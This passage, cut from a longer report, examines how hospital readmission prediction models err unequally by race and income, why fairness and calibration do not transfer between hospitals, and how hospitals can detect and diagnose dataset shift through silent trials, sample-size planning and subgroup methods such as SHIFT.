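|---|---|---|---|---|
| LACE, Maryland | 72% / 63% | 11% / 16% | 71% / 65% | 11% / 15% |
| LACE, Florida | 71% / 60% | 12% / 18% | 70% / 64% | 12% / 16% |
| HOSPITAL, Maryland | 75% / 69% | 10% / 12% | 75% / 69% | 10% / 12% |
| HOSPITAL, Florida | 71% / 59% | 12% / 14% | 71% / 64% | 11% / 14% |
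| CMS as published, Maryland | 34% / 24% | 43% / 54% | 32% / 26% | 45% / 51% |
| CMS as published, Florida | 47% / 28% | 34% / 47% | 44% / 38% | 35% / 40% |
| CMS refitted, Maryland | 31% / 26% | 31% / 35% | 30% / 27% | 31% / 35% |
| CMS refitted, Florida | 41% / 28% | 30% / 38% | 40% / 35% | 31% / 34% |

In every row, white and higher-income patients have more false negatives, and Black and low-income patients have more false positives. The paper reports a p-value of 0.41 for the racial gap in LACE's false negatives in Maryland, which would mean that a gap this large could easily arise by chance. That is hard to believe, because the rates are based on about 80,000 readmissions of Black patients and 115,000 of white patients, enough to estimate the gap to within about half a percentage point.

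The rows for different models are harder to compare. The published CMS model missed fewer readmissions than LACE largely because it marked about half of the patients in Maryland, while LACE marked 14%. LACE missed 69% of readmissions here, compared with 45% in Belouali and colleagues' Maryland data, where the same cut-off marked 28% of patients. One possible reason is that inpatient databases leave out emergency visits that end with the patient going home, which count towards the LACE score.

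### Unequal errors from correct predictions

A model can produce this pattern even if every risk it predicts is right. Suppose a hospital discharges 500 patients from each of two groups. Every patient has a risk of either 10% or 30%, and the model flags the patients whose risk is 30%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a 10% risk (not marked) | 400 | 300 |
| Patients with a 30% risk (marked) | 100 | 200 |
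| Returns among patients not marked | 40 | 30 |
| Returns among marked patients | 30 | 60 |
| False negative rate | 40 of 70 (57%) | 30 of 90 (33%) |
| False positive rate | 70 of 430 (16%) | 140 of 410 (34%) |

The model treats patients with the same risk identically. Its error rates differ because group B has more high-risk patients, so marked patients make up a larger share of both its returns and its non-returns. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) calls such rates infra-marginal, meaning that they depend on patients far from the cut-off. A higher false positive rate may mean that a group faces a lower cut-off or that its members have higher risks, and the rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

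Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that the error rates of any yes-or-no prediction obey an identity, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies to a worked example:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR}).$$

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, $p$ is the share of the group that returns, and PPV is the share of marked patients who return. In the table, PPV is 30% in both groups but $p$ is 14% in one and 18% in the other, so FPR and FNR can't both be equal across the groups. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) gives the only exceptions, which are when the groups have equal rates of the outcome or when the model separates the two outcomes perfectly, which no readmission model comes close to doing.

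A separate cut-off for each group can equalise one of the error rates. In the worked example, 50% of one group and 30% of the other have the outcome. A lower cut-off for the second group raises its false positive rate to 26.9%, the same as the first group's. But two people with the same score may then get different treatment because of their group.

### Are hospitals neglecting white patients?

Wang, Weiner and colleagues argue that the high scores of Black and low-income patients in Maryland and Florida probably reflected real need, because these patients had more chronic illness and longer stays. Some of the "false positives" may have been people who needed to come back but put off care or couldn't get it. White and richer patients may use hospitals more readily, and so return even when their risk is low. Wang and colleagues therefore reject the literal reading of the error rates, which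 is that hospitals miss more chances to help white and richer patients and waste more effort on Black and poorer ones. A hospital that acted on that reading would move help away from its sicker patients.

The published figures allow a partial test, because they also determine how often marked and unmarked patients returned:

| Model and state | Marked patients who returned, white / Black | Unmarked patients who returned, white / Black |
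|---|---|---|
| LACE, Maryland | 24% / 25% | 9.2% / 9.9% |
| LACE, Florida | 27% / 32% | 11.6% / 13.1% |
| HOSPITAL, Maryland | 24% / 28% | 9.4% / 10.3% |
| HOSPITAL, Florida | 29% / 38% | 11.5% / 12.4% |

These numbers support the view that LACE's higher false negative rate among white patients is not a sign of neglect. White patients it did not flag were readmitted slightly less often than unflagged Black patients. Per 1,000 discharges in Maryland, LACE missed about 80 readmissions in each group. The rates differ because it caught 47 readmissions per 1,000 discharges among Black patients and only 31 among white patients.

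Unmet need explains the pattern less well. If many marked Black patients had needed to come back but stayed away, we would expect a smaller share of them to return than of marked white patients. They returned about as often in one row and more often in the other three. A difference in risk between the groups is enough to produce the whole pattern, without assuming that one group overuses hospitals or that the other goes without care.

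This doesn't rule out unmet need, because recorded returns don't measure it. One commercial tool chose patients for extra care by predicting their future medical costs. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* recounts that Black patients were less likely to get a place than white patients with the same need, because unequal access to care had kept their costs down. Readmission is also a measure of care used, so a readmission model could make the same mistake.

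A better test would compare Black and white patients with the same score, which the Maryland and Florida study does not do. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* makes this comparison for a model that predicts unplanned hospital admissions in general, not only readmissions. At the same predicted risk, Black and Hispanic patients were admitted more often than white patients. A hospital that chose patients by that score would give Black and Hispanic patients too little priority.

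### Brier scores that do not measure calibration

Wang, Weiner and colleagues report that the models were better calibrated for white and higher-income patients, based on the Brier score. This is the average of $(p_i - y_i)^2$, where $p_i$ is a patient's predicted risk and $y_i$ is 1 if the patient returned and 0 if not. But their Brier scores equal, to the two decimal places given, the share of wrong classifications in all 40 combinations of model, state and patient group.

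That would happen if they had put the labels "high risk" and "low risk" into the formula as 1 and 0 instead of predicted risks. Each wrong label would then add 1 and each right one 0, so the average would be the error rate. Another sign is that the scores are worse than sensible predicted risks would give. Predicting 11.3% for every discharge in Maryland would give a Brier score of 0.10, while the best in the study is 0.16.

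The paper also reports excellent goodness of fit, citing Hosmer-Lemeshow tests with p-values below 0.001. A low p-value in that test is evidence of a bad fit, though with millions of discharges even a trivial misfit would produce one. It therefore remains unknown how closely the models' predicted risks match actual readmission rates for each racial group in the two states.

### What refitting on state data changed

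The CMS model is the study's one direct test of whether local data help. In this table, each gap is the rate for Black patients minus the rate for white patients, in percentage points:

| | AUC | Gap in false negatives | Gap in false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland, as published | 0.66 | −10 | +11 |
| Maryland, refitted | 0.74 | −5 | +4 |
| Florida, as published | 0.65 | −18 | +13 |
| Florida, refitted | 0.69 | −13 | +8 |

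Refitting improved the ranking and narrowed the racial gaps in both states, though a large gap in false negatives remained in Florida. Income gaps also narrowed, by 3 points in Maryland and by a point or less in Florida.

Refitting also raised the average predicted risk, from 10.5% to 14.7% in Maryland and from 10.3% to 16.5% in Florida. The paper calls the refitted predictions too high, but it compares them with the readmission rate for all discharges, while the model covers only the medicine group. Because the model was refitted to a random half of that group, its average prediction for the group should be about right. If so, the published coefficients underestimated the average risk by nearly 30% in Maryland and nearly 40% in Florida.

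The published percentages also missed most of the difference between Black and white patients. In Florida, the average predicted risk was only 0.7 percentage points higher for Black patients than for white patients in the published version, but 3.0 points higher in the refitted version. A hospital that used the published percentages would have thought its Black and white patients were about equally likely to return.

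Some of this improvement may have little to do with place, because CMS developed its measure for older Medicare patients and the state data include adults of all ages. The test patients came from the same hospitals as the patients used for refitting, so the result doesn't show how well the refitted model would work at a hospital that supplied no data.

### Smaller gaps where more patients are Black

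The racial gaps varied from hospital to hospital, more in Florida than in Maryland. Chance must account for some of the extreme values. At a hospital with 30 returns by Black patients, an underlying false negative rate of 65% could be measured as 50% or 80%.

Wang, Weiner and colleagues then grouped the hospitals by the share of their patients who were Black. As the share rose, the gaps shrank towards zero, most clearly in Maryland hospitals where more than half of the patients were Black. In Florida hospitals above the same threshold, the gaps for LACE and HOSPITAL reversed. The groups overlap, since a hospital above 50% also counts among those above 20%, which makes the trend look smoother than separate groups would.

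In Maryland, the hospitals where more than 70% of patients were Black stood in poor neighbourhoods, and their white and Black patients had similar readmission rates, both above average. Groups with similar risks tend to have similar error rates, so similar error rates at these hospitals don't show that their care is fairer. The similar readmission rates fit Joynt and colleagues' finding that Medicare patients' readmission rates depended more on the kind of hospital than on race.

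Part of the statewide gap is therefore a difference between hospitals, since many Black patients went to high-risk hospitals and most white patients went elsewhere.

Within a single hospital or health system, the gaps between groups can be very small. *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026) tested a model on 62,285 discharges from the Boston hospital that supplied the MIMIC-IV data and found a false negative rate of 38.6% for white patients and 38.7% for Black patients. Across age groups, the rate ranged only from 37.6% to 39.1%. The small difference by age is surprising, since ClinicLLM did much worse with older patients in New York, and the test would be worth repeating elsewhere.

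The racial gap was also small in the national health system run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, trained a model on cases from 2013 to predict readmission after surgery. It caught 2 percentage points more of the readmissions among Black patients than among white patients, a difference well within chance. The racial gap in accuracy stayed steady over the next ten years, even as the model's overall accuracy fell. The gap between the sexes was large, with the model catching 14 percentage points fewer of women's readmissions than of men's. Women were readmitted less often, so a single cut-off would again be expected to produce this pattern.

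Whether a model counts as fair also depends on the test. *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models* reviews a study by Lucas and colleagues of 112,077 patients who had colorectal cancer surgery. Their four readmission models had significantly different error rates by race, yet all four passed the "four-fifths rule" for Black and white patients. The rule comes from US employment law and compares how often each group gets the favourable prediction, regardless of whether the predictions are right.

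The cut-off also affects how much the errors differ between groups. *Supporting long-term condition management* describes a Scottish model of readmission within 90 days, for which 57% of the training patients lived in the most deprived fifth of areas. The model caught a larger share of readmissions among patients from deprived areas than among those from affluent ones, as in Maryland and Florida, and this gap widened as the cut-off rose. A hospital that raises its cut-off because it is short of nurses may therefore widen the gap without changing the model.

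### Fairness does not travel with the model

None of these studies trained a readmission model at one hospital and then compared its errors by race at another. The closest evidence is older and concerns other outcomes in intensive care. In *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022) used the eICU database to predict deaths in hospital from 14 inputs, mostly vital signs and blood tests. They trained models at one hospital and tested them at another, using the ten hospitals with the most stays, and then did the same with four regions of the United States. To measure fairness, they grouped Black, Hispanic and Asian patients together and compared the group's false negative rate with that of all other patients.

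| Median result at the new site | Between hospitals | Between regions |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.801 | 0.804 |
| Calibration slope (1 is ideal) | 0.853 | 0.968 |
| Gap in false negative rate, either direction | 9 points | 4 points |

A slope below 1 means the predictions are too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones. Pooling hospitals by region almost corrected this, but gaps between the groups remained. Moving a model sometimes put minority patients at a disadvantage and sometimes the majority, and a good AUC or slope did not show how large the gap was. Singh and colleagues conclude that hospitals must check fairness separately.

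The advice is sound, but the gaps may be mostly noise. Each hospital test used 1,631 stays, which would include about 100 deaths. Suppose 20 of those were of minority patients, and the model's true miss rate was 25% in both groups. Chance alone would then produce a gap of more than 7 points half the time. For the regional tests, with 5,000 stays each, the same assumptions give about 4 points, which is what the researchers found. Tests of this size can't show whether a model is fair.

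*Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) reports that adding other hospitals' records to the training data in eICU helped some groups of patients more than others. The change in a group's AUC was not significantly related to how many of its members the new data contained, or to how similar the other hospital's patients were.

In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) tried to make a model fair before applying it to a different group of patients. The model predicted which intensive-care patients in Boston would stay more than three days. They trained it on 17,641 patients in general units and applied it to 10,442 patients in the same hospital's cardiac units. Accuracy differed by about 7 points between age groups in both settings, but the model was less accurate for patients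 aged 45 to 64 than for others in the general units and more accurate for them in the cardiac units.

They next adjusted the predictions so that error rates were equal across age groups in the general units. The accuracy gap in those units fell from 7 points to 0.8. In the cardiac units, where staff would have used the model, the gap rose to 11.4 points, so the correction had made the model less fair there.

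There is a mathematical reason for this. Differences in error rates between groups are sure to carry over only if

$$p_0(x \mid a, y) = p_1(x \mid a, y),$$

where $a$ is the patient's group and 0 and 1 are the source and the target, as before. For a readmission model, this would mean that the Black patients who return have the same mix of diagnoses, earlier admissions and lengths of stay at both hospitals, and likewise for every other group, including the patients who do not return. Given how much hospitals differ in whom they admit and what they record, that will rarely hold. The experiment itself involved age and not race, and a move between specialties that may be harder than a move between two general hospitals.

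### When follow-up places are limited

How unequal errors affect patients depends on how the hospital uses the scores. Wang, Landers and colleagues note that hospitals often set the cut-off by how many patients they have the resources to help. If the number of places is fixed, giving one to a patient leaves one fewer for the others.

Suppose the invented hospital above can follow up 300 of its 1,000 patients. It picks everyone with a 30% risk, 100 from group A and 200 from group B, and so reaches 90 of the 160 patients who will return. It misses 57% of returns in group A and 33% in group B. Its managers could equalise these rates by moving 50 places from B to A, but group A has no more high-risk patients, so those places would go to people with a 10% risk. The hospital would then miss half of the returns in each group and reach 80 returning patients instead of 90, with 5 more from group A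 and 15 fewer from group B.

The same would happen in Maryland if a hospital took LACE's false negative rates as a sign of neglect. LACE flags 186 of every 1,000 Black patients and 129 of every 1,000 white patients. To catch a larger share of white patients' readmissions with the same staff, the hospital would have to replace some of the flagged Black patients with white patients whose risk is no higher.

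A model that underestimates one group's risk can direct scarce care away from the patients most likely to be readmitted. Kent, Paulus and colleagues (2020), in *When predictions are used to allocate scarce health care resources*, argue that ranking matters more than calibration when resources are scarce. This is true if the predictions are too high or too low for everyone alike, but an error that affects one group more than another can change the ranking. Suppose the 200 high-risk patients in group B have a 35% risk, but a model from another hospital predicts 25% because its records leave out some hardship they face. If there are only 100 places, they all go to group A's high-risk patients, whose 30% risk the model predicts correctly, even though group B's are more likely to be readmitted.

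The AUC within each group would not reveal this problem, because the model still ranks each group's own members in the right order. A hospital with few places needs to know whether Black and white patients with the same score return equally often, and the equal AUCs that some of these studies report for the two groups do not show this.

Hospitals can also have unequal numbers of places relative to their patients' needs. Now suppose hospitals A and B each have 100 places. Hospital A can follow up all of its patients with a 30% risk, but hospital B can follow up only half of its own. If most of hospital B's patients are Black, Black patients with a 30% risk will get less follow-up than white patients with the same risk, even if the model is perfect and both hospitals use it in the same way. Only moving staff or money from hospital A to hospital B would close that gap.

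All of this measures how many patients are reached, not how many are helped. Kent and colleagues warn that it may be very hard to predict who will benefit from scarce care. The patients most likely to return may include some whom a phone call would not keep out of hospital. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a calculator for urinary infections in small children. The newer version, which no longer uses race, came closer to catching the same share of infections in Black children as in other children. The estimated value of the resulting care, after accounting for the downsides of tests, treatment and missed infections, hardly changed. The gap in that value between the groups shrank by about half. The researchers attributed this to chance, but a larger study might find a benefit.

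Staff don't always follow the score either. Wang, Landers and colleagues cite a readmission model whose scores matched actual enrolment in the prevention programme for only 65% of patients. The judgement of nurses and doctors therefore also affects who gets the follow-up, and an audit of the model's errors would miss any bias in their judgement.

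## Detecting a shift and finding its cause

A model's accuracy and fairness can both change when it moves to a new hospital, so the target hospital needs to run its own checks. It can compare its patients' records with the source hospital's immediately. Comparing the model's predictions with actual readmissions means waiting at least 30 days after patients are discharged, and longer if the hospital relies on insurance claims to learn of readmissions elsewhere. A hospital with several years of usable past records can do both checks immediately.

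### Comparing records before anyone returns

The simplest comparison takes one input at a time. For a number such as age, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the two hospitals' cumulative distributions:

$$Z = \sup_z |F_0(z) - F_1(z)|,$$

where $F_d(z)$ is the share of hospital $d$'s patients with a value of $z$ or less. If 30% of the source's patients and 45% of the target's are 60 or younger, and no other age gives a wider gap, $Z$ is 0.15. For a category such as type of insurance, a chi-squared test compares the number of patients in each category with the number expected if both hospitals had the same proportions.

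Each additional test adds a chance of a false alarm. With 27 unrelated inputs and a 5% false alarm rate for each, comparing two identical hospitals would set off at least one alarm 75% of the time. The Bonferroni correction makes each test stricter by dividing the 5% by the number of tests. With 500 patients from each hospital, $Z$ would then have to exceed about 0.12 to set off an alarm.

Testing each input separately misses changes in how the inputs combine. Suppose half of the patients at each hospital have heart failure and half have diabetes. At the source hospital, every patient has exactly one of the two, while at the target hospital, half have both and half have neither. A test of either diagnosis alone finds no difference, although no combination of the two diagnoses occurs at both hospitals.

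Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole records. It needs a measure of how alike two patients are, usually

$$\kappa(x, x') = e^{-\lVert x - x' \rVert^2/\sigma},$$

which is 1 for identical records and falls towards 0 as they differ. The constant $\sigma$ is set to the typical distance between patients. The squared discrepancy is the average likeness of two source patients, plus that of two target patients, minus twice that of a source patient and a target patient. In the example, two patients from the same hospital have an average likeness of 0.57 and two from different hospitals 0.37, so the result is $0.57 + 0.57 - 2 \times 0.37 = 0.40$. With identical hospitals it would be about 0. To see whether chance could explain the result, an analyst shuffles the hospital labels many times and recalculates it.

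Another method is to train a classifier to predict which hospital a record came from. The analyst mixes equal numbers of records from both hospitals, trains the classifier on half of them and tests it on the rest. If the hospitals' patients are alike, it will be right about 50% of the time. With 500 test records, an accuracy above about 54% would be unlikely to be due to chance. Some classifiers can miss a real difference. A logistic regression without interaction terms would score 50% in the heart failure and diabetes example, because neither diagnosis alone helps predict the hospital.

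*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared these methods on two image datasets, altered for instance by adding noise or removing examples of one class. MMD becomes slow with many records and weak with many inputs. Running an existing classifier on the original and altered images and comparing its outputs worked best overall. For readmission, this would mean comparing the predicted risks at the two hospitals with a single test. But the method may work less well there, because a readmission model gives only one number to compare, while an image classifier with ten classes gives ten.

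The classifier that separates hospitals also ranks patients by how typical they are of the target hospital. A doctor can read the records at the top of the list and may recognise what they share.

### Differences that do no harm

With enough records, a test will find a difference between nearly any two hospitals. If each supplied 100,000 patients, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test above would flag a gap of less than 1 percentage point. Feng and colleagues ran into this problem when they applied their readmission model to heart failure patients. They found a significant change in the average of almost every input, which gave them little idea why accuracy had fallen.

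A change in an input does no harm if the model ignores that input or is equally accurate for all its values. To test for harm, Rabanser and colleagues suggest obtaining the true outcomes for the records that look most typical of the target and checking the model's accuracy on those alone. Obtaining readmission outcomes means waiting a month or finding similar patients in past records.

Matching inputs don't guarantee that a model will work at another hospital either. In the earlier example of unrecorded financial hardship, patients with identical records had a 13% risk of readmission at one hospital and 19% at the other, a difference that no test of the inputs could have detected.

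### Estimating the error without local outcomes

Under some conditions, a hospital can estimate a model's error on its own patients before it knows their outcomes. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) do this for cases where even the source hospital knows only some outcomes, a problem statisticians call selective labels. For example, a blood test result exists only for patients whose doctor ordered the test. Similarly, a hospital may be able to trace readmissions elsewhere only for patients with a certain insurer.

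Let $L$ be the model's error on a patient, and let $D$ be 1 if the patient's outcome is known and 0 if not. The expected error at the target is

$$\psi = E_0\!\left[\frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)} \cdot \frac{D}{\pi(x)}\, L\right],$$

where $\pi(x)$ is the chance that the source knows the outcome of a patient with record $x$. The first fraction gives more weight to patients who are more common at the target, and the second to patients whose outcomes are usually missing.

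In the earlier frailty example, 30% of the source's patients and 50% of the target's were frail, and the source's error rates were 30% for frail patients and 10% for others. Suppose outcomes are known for 80% of the source's frail patients and 40% of the rest. The error rate among those patients would be 19%, although the source's true rate is 16%. The formula counts each frail patient with a known outcome 2.08 times and each non-frail patient with a known outcome 1.79 times, which gives an estimate of 20% for the target.

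But the target's actual error rate in that example was 25%. The missing 5 points came from outcome shift, which the method assumes away. It makes four assumptions:

- Among source patients with the same record, those with known outcomes have the same risk as those without.
- Patients with the same record have the same risk at both hospitals.
- Every kind of patient at the source has some chance of a known outcome.
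- No kind of patient is vastly more common at the target than at the source.

Data from before the move cannot confirm the first two. The method also requires the hospital to know which outcomes are missing, but many readmission datasets record an untraced return as "not readmitted".

Ulichney and Coston tested their method on intensive-care data from hospitals in the eICU database. The source hospital had typical demographics. One target hospital had younger patients and more Black patients, another had more white patients, and the third had older patients and more patients of unknown or "other" ethnicity. They simulated the outcomes so that the true error was known. Their method had the least bias at all three targets, and its typical error was among the lowest, though the results at one target were too uncertain to rank the methods.

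They then used real laboratory results, such as raised troponin, a sign of heart damage. For some outcomes, correcting for the different mix of patients increased the expected error considerably. Untested patients have no results to check against, so this part of the study cannot show which estimate was right.

Further simulations broke the assumptions one by one. All the methods became increasingly biased when patients with the same record had different risks at the two hospitals, or when something unrecorded affected both the outcome and whether it was known. Because outcome shift is likely for readmission, a favorable estimate is only a weak reason to go ahead with a model, though an unfavorable one is still a good reason to stop.

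### Running the model silently

The next check uses the target hospital's own outcomes. In a silent run, the hospital feeds live records into the model, stores the predicted risks, and checks thirty days after each discharge whether the patient was readmitted. Staff must not see the predictions, because they might act on them. If nurses phoned every high-risk patient and the calls worked, fewer of those patients would be readmitted, and a good model would appear to overestimate their risk.

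*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes such a run at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. From January to June 2024, a model predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions, and clinicians did not see the predictions. Po and colleagues propose the same first step for their Taiwanese readmission model. Before switching the model on, the hospital would also check calibration, results for subgroups and the extra work for nurses. After that, a high score would only prompt a nurse to review the patient, not decide where the patient went after discharge.

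A silent run can also expose problems that a test on old records would miss. For example, an input may arrive too late because staff enter diagnosis codes only after the patient has left. Hwang and colleagues point out that researchers usually test readmission models on the day of discharge, while most of the help that hospitals offer takes time to arrange. They suggest measuring how well a model predicts at several points during the stay.

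The way silent trials are run varies widely. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 published examples from 2015 to 2025 and no formal guidelines for running one. Most of the trials reported technical measures such as AUC. Far fewer checked the model's outputs against what on-site clinicians found to be true. In a readmission study, that check would include finding out whether patients had been readmitted to a different hospital.

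*Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) describes the lack of local evidence on performance, equity and safety as a major gap in knowledge about medical AI. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), McCradden leads Project CANAIRI, which is writing guidance for silent trials, and would like such trials to become mandatory.

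### How many discharges are enough

Suppose a hospital runs a model silently for 500 discharges and 12% of the patients are readmitted. That is 60 readmissions, with about 6 in a group that makes up a tenth of patients. The table shows how far chance alone could move the results of a well-calibrated model that has a true AUC of 0.70 and misses half of all readmissions. Each range would contain the measured value about 95% of the time.

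| | All 500 patients | A group of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Readmissions | 46 to 74 | 2 to 11 |
| Readmission rate | 9% to 15% | 4% to 22% |
| AUC | 0.63 to 0.77 | 0.48 to 0.92 |
| False negative rate | 37% to 63% | 17% to 83% |

From the overall results, the hospital could detect a severe loss of accuracy but not a moderate one. It could learn almost nothing from the group's results. To measure the group's false negative rate to within 10 percentage points either way, the hospital would need about 96 readmissions in the group, which would require about 8,000 discharges in all.

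Researchers have often relied on rules of thumb that require at least 100 readmitted and 100 other patients to measure AUC and the calibration slope, and 200 of each to draw a calibration curve. At a 12% readmission rate, that means about 830 and 1,670 discharges. These sample sizes suit AUC better than calibration. For a model that detects blood clots, *External validation of clinical prediction models* reports that 100 cases gave an AUC interval 0.09 wide on average. The interval for the calibration slope was 0.46 wide, and still 0.33 wide with 200 cases. An interval from 0.8 to 1.2, around the ideal slope of 1, would leave a hospital unsure whether the model's high risk predictions were too high or too low.

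Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, recommend a separate calculation for each model. The researcher states the expected outcome rate, AUC and spread of predicted risks, then chooses how precise each result should be. There are four results to consider:

- the ratio of observed to predicted cases
- the calibration slope
- the AUC
- the net benefit, which weighs patients correctly marked against those marked unnecessarily

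Each requires its own number of patients, and the largest is the minimum for the study.

One example is a model that predicts which COVID-19 inpatients will get worse, with an outcome rate of 43% and an AUC of 0.77. Estimating the AUC requires 347 patients, the ratio 423 and the slope 949, so the study needs 949. In simulations with 100 patients, a perfectly calibrated model could look badly wrong. Among patients with a predicted risk under 5%, the observed rate ranged from 0 to about 30%.

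Readmission models need more patients than this, because readmission is less common and the predicted risks are usually closer together. By the same method, a model with an AUC of 0.70 and a 12% readmission rate needs about 1,000 discharges to estimate the AUC with equal precision, and about 3,400 to do so for the calibration slope. These figures assume that the log odds of the predicted risks follow two bell curves of equal width, one for patients who return and one for those who do not. A hospital with 500 discharges a month would take two months to check the model's ranking and seven to check its calibration.

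The same calibration check in a group that makes up a tenth of patients would take nearly six years, by which time the patients and the records would have changed. Past records can supply part of the sample. Otherwise, the hospital has to accept a less precise estimate for small groups or combine its results with those of similar hospitals. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) adapts the method of Riley and colleagues so that researchers can calculate how likely a study is to reach its target precision, including within minority groups. A hospital could use this to learn in advance whether its test is likely to be precise enough for a small group.

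### Finding the patients behind a fall in accuracy

When Hwang and colleagues tested Epic's readmission model in Lucerne, they found its calibration disappointing. They suggest several possible reasons, including differences in the patients, the readmission rate, the definition of readmission and how staff measured the inputs. Each would call for a different remedy.

The two-part decomposition divides an increase in error between covariate shift and outcome shift, but only on average. A model that is right for 85% of patients at one hospital and 83% at another might have become much worse for one group and slightly better for the rest. Singh and colleagues, who used that decomposition in their 2025 paper on model decay, developed a method called SHIFT to find such groups. It requires records with outcomes from both hospitals, and none that the model was trained on. The steps are as follows:

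1. The analyst decides how small a group and how small an increase in error are worth acting on. For readmission, Singh and colleagues chose 5% of patients and 2 percentage points.
2. The analyst splits the records in half. The first half serves to estimate the model's error rate for each kind of patient at each hospital, $Z_0(x)$ and $Z_1(x)$, and how much more common each kind is at the target.
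3. These estimates suggest which groups to test. For outcome shift, the group consists of patients for whom $Z_1(x) - Z_0(x)$ exceeds the chosen increase. For covariate shift, a search finds a group whose mix has moved furthest towards patients the model often gets wrong.
4. The second half of the records serves to test whether the error in each group really increased by more than the chosen amount.
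5. If it did, the analyst tests whether a change in one input, or a few, would be enough to explain the increase.

Splitting the records prevents the common mistake of taking a chance result for a real problem. In any dataset, the model will perform badly on some group by chance, and testing that group on the same records used to identify it would seem to confirm the problem.

In the last step, each input gets an imaginary hospital of its own. To test whether a change in the mix of one input $x_s$ explains a covariate shift, the analyst gives the imaginary hospital the target's values of that input and keeps the source's pattern for all the others, $x_{-s}$:

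$$p_s(x) = p_1(x_s)\,p_0(x_{-s} \mid x_s).$$

For an outcome shift, the imaginary hospital's risks depend only on the source's risk for each patient and the chosen input. If the error in every group is about the same at the target and the imaginary hospital, the input could explain the shift.

A low p-value therefore signals a problem in step 4 but rules out an input as the cause in step 5. The inputs that remain are possible causes. With few records, the test can rule out very little, so a long list of possible causes may only mean that there was too little data. Singh and colleagues leave it to a human expert to check which one is the real cause.

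SHIFT can also miss problems. In simulations where the change affected only about 8% of patients, it detected an outcome shift in 56% of runs and a covariate shift in 94%, compared with 6% and 46% for MMD. A hospital that finds no shift with SHIFT may therefore still have a group of patients who are affected by one.

### The emergency visits that were counted differently

Singh and colleagues used SHIFT on a model that predicted 30-day readmission among patients with heart failure. The model was trained on 22,403 records from an academic hospital, and they applied it to a safety-net hospital. They compared 7,468 other records from the academic hospital with 6,515 from the safety-net hospital, using 27 inputs. The readmission rate was 12.4% at the academic hospital and 18.5% at the safety-net hospital.

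Accuracy was 6.1 percentage points lower at the safety-net hospital. That drop alone is weak evidence about the model, because it equals the difference between the two hospitals' readmission rates. A useless model that predicted no one would return would be right for 87.6% of patients at the academic hospital and 81.5% at the safety-net hospital, the same 6.1-point drop.

The subgroup results were more informative. SHIFT detected both covariate and outcome shift. The subgroup it identified for covariate shift made up 41.8% of the safety-net hospital's patients, and accuracy in that subgroup fell by 15.4 points. Patients with many emergency visits were among those most affected. The number of emergency visits was also the leading suspected cause of both kinds of shift, and the model relied on it about twice as heavily as on any other input.

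Singh and colleagues write that such a result is to be expected, because patients of safety-net hospitals go to emergency departments for very different reasons. They also checked how each hospital's visits had been extracted from its database, because when one input appears to cause both kinds of shift, its definition may have changed. They found that the two hospitals had extracted visits differently. After they corrected this, covariate shift no longer caused a significant fall in accuracy in any group.

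The correction may not have fully solved the problem. The paper does not report how much accuracy returned or whether the outcome shift remained, and an effect that is no longer significant may still exist. Patients at the two hospitals may well also use emergency departments differently. But without the check, a data error would have looked like a difference between rich and poor patients.

A data error can easily be mistaken for a difference between patient groups. In the earlier LACE example, a 74-year-old woman had one emergency visit in the previous six months and a readmission risk of about 14%. If a database query also counted the visit that began her current stay, she would have two, and her predicted risk would rise to about 17%. If only the safety-net hospital used that query, the error would affect mostly poor patients. An audit that combined both hospitals' patients would then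 find that the model overestimated poor patients' risk. The hospital might respond by adding income to the model or adjusting poor patients' scores, even though it only needed to fix the query.

Outcome data can also be wrong. Po and colleagues had earlier reported that 9.7% of their patients were readmitted, but that figure covered only days 15 to 30 after discharge. The correct 30-day rate was about one in five. A hospital with a similar 30-day rate would have concluded from the first figure that its own patients were about twice as likely to return.

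A hospital should therefore check its data before it looks for differences between populations. Khattak, Subasri and colleagues (2023), in *MLHOps*, recommend testing whether the data are complete, correctly formatted and plausible, and having clinicians review them. A plausibility check might have caught the suspiciously high urea nitrogen values in the Dresden study. Khattak and colleagues also recommend a common data model, a shared format into which each hospital converts its records. Conversion takes a lot of manual work, and although the format gives an emergency visit the same name everywhere, someone still has to decide which visits to count.

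### Correcting the model for one group only

Once an analyst knows which patients are affected, it may be possible to change the model only for them. Singh and colleagues tried this outside medicine, with a model of public health insurance. Like the model Feng and colleagues studied, it was moved from Nebraska to Louisiana. Its accuracy was 13.7 points lower there, and 19.4 points lower in one group that made up half of the Louisiana records. The suspected causes were demographic inputs such as sex, age and marital status.

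They used 2,000 Louisiana records to fit a second model, which adjusted the first model's predictions according to the demographic inputs. They applied it only to the affected group and left everyone else's predictions alone. For comparison, they also retrained the whole model on the same records. These were the AUCs on 2,440 other people:

| | Everyone | Group harmed by the move | Group harmed by full retraining |
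|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.692 | 0.590 | – |
| Fully retrained model | 0.730 | 0.673 | 0.418 |
| Targeted update | 0.748 | 0.677 | 0.664 |

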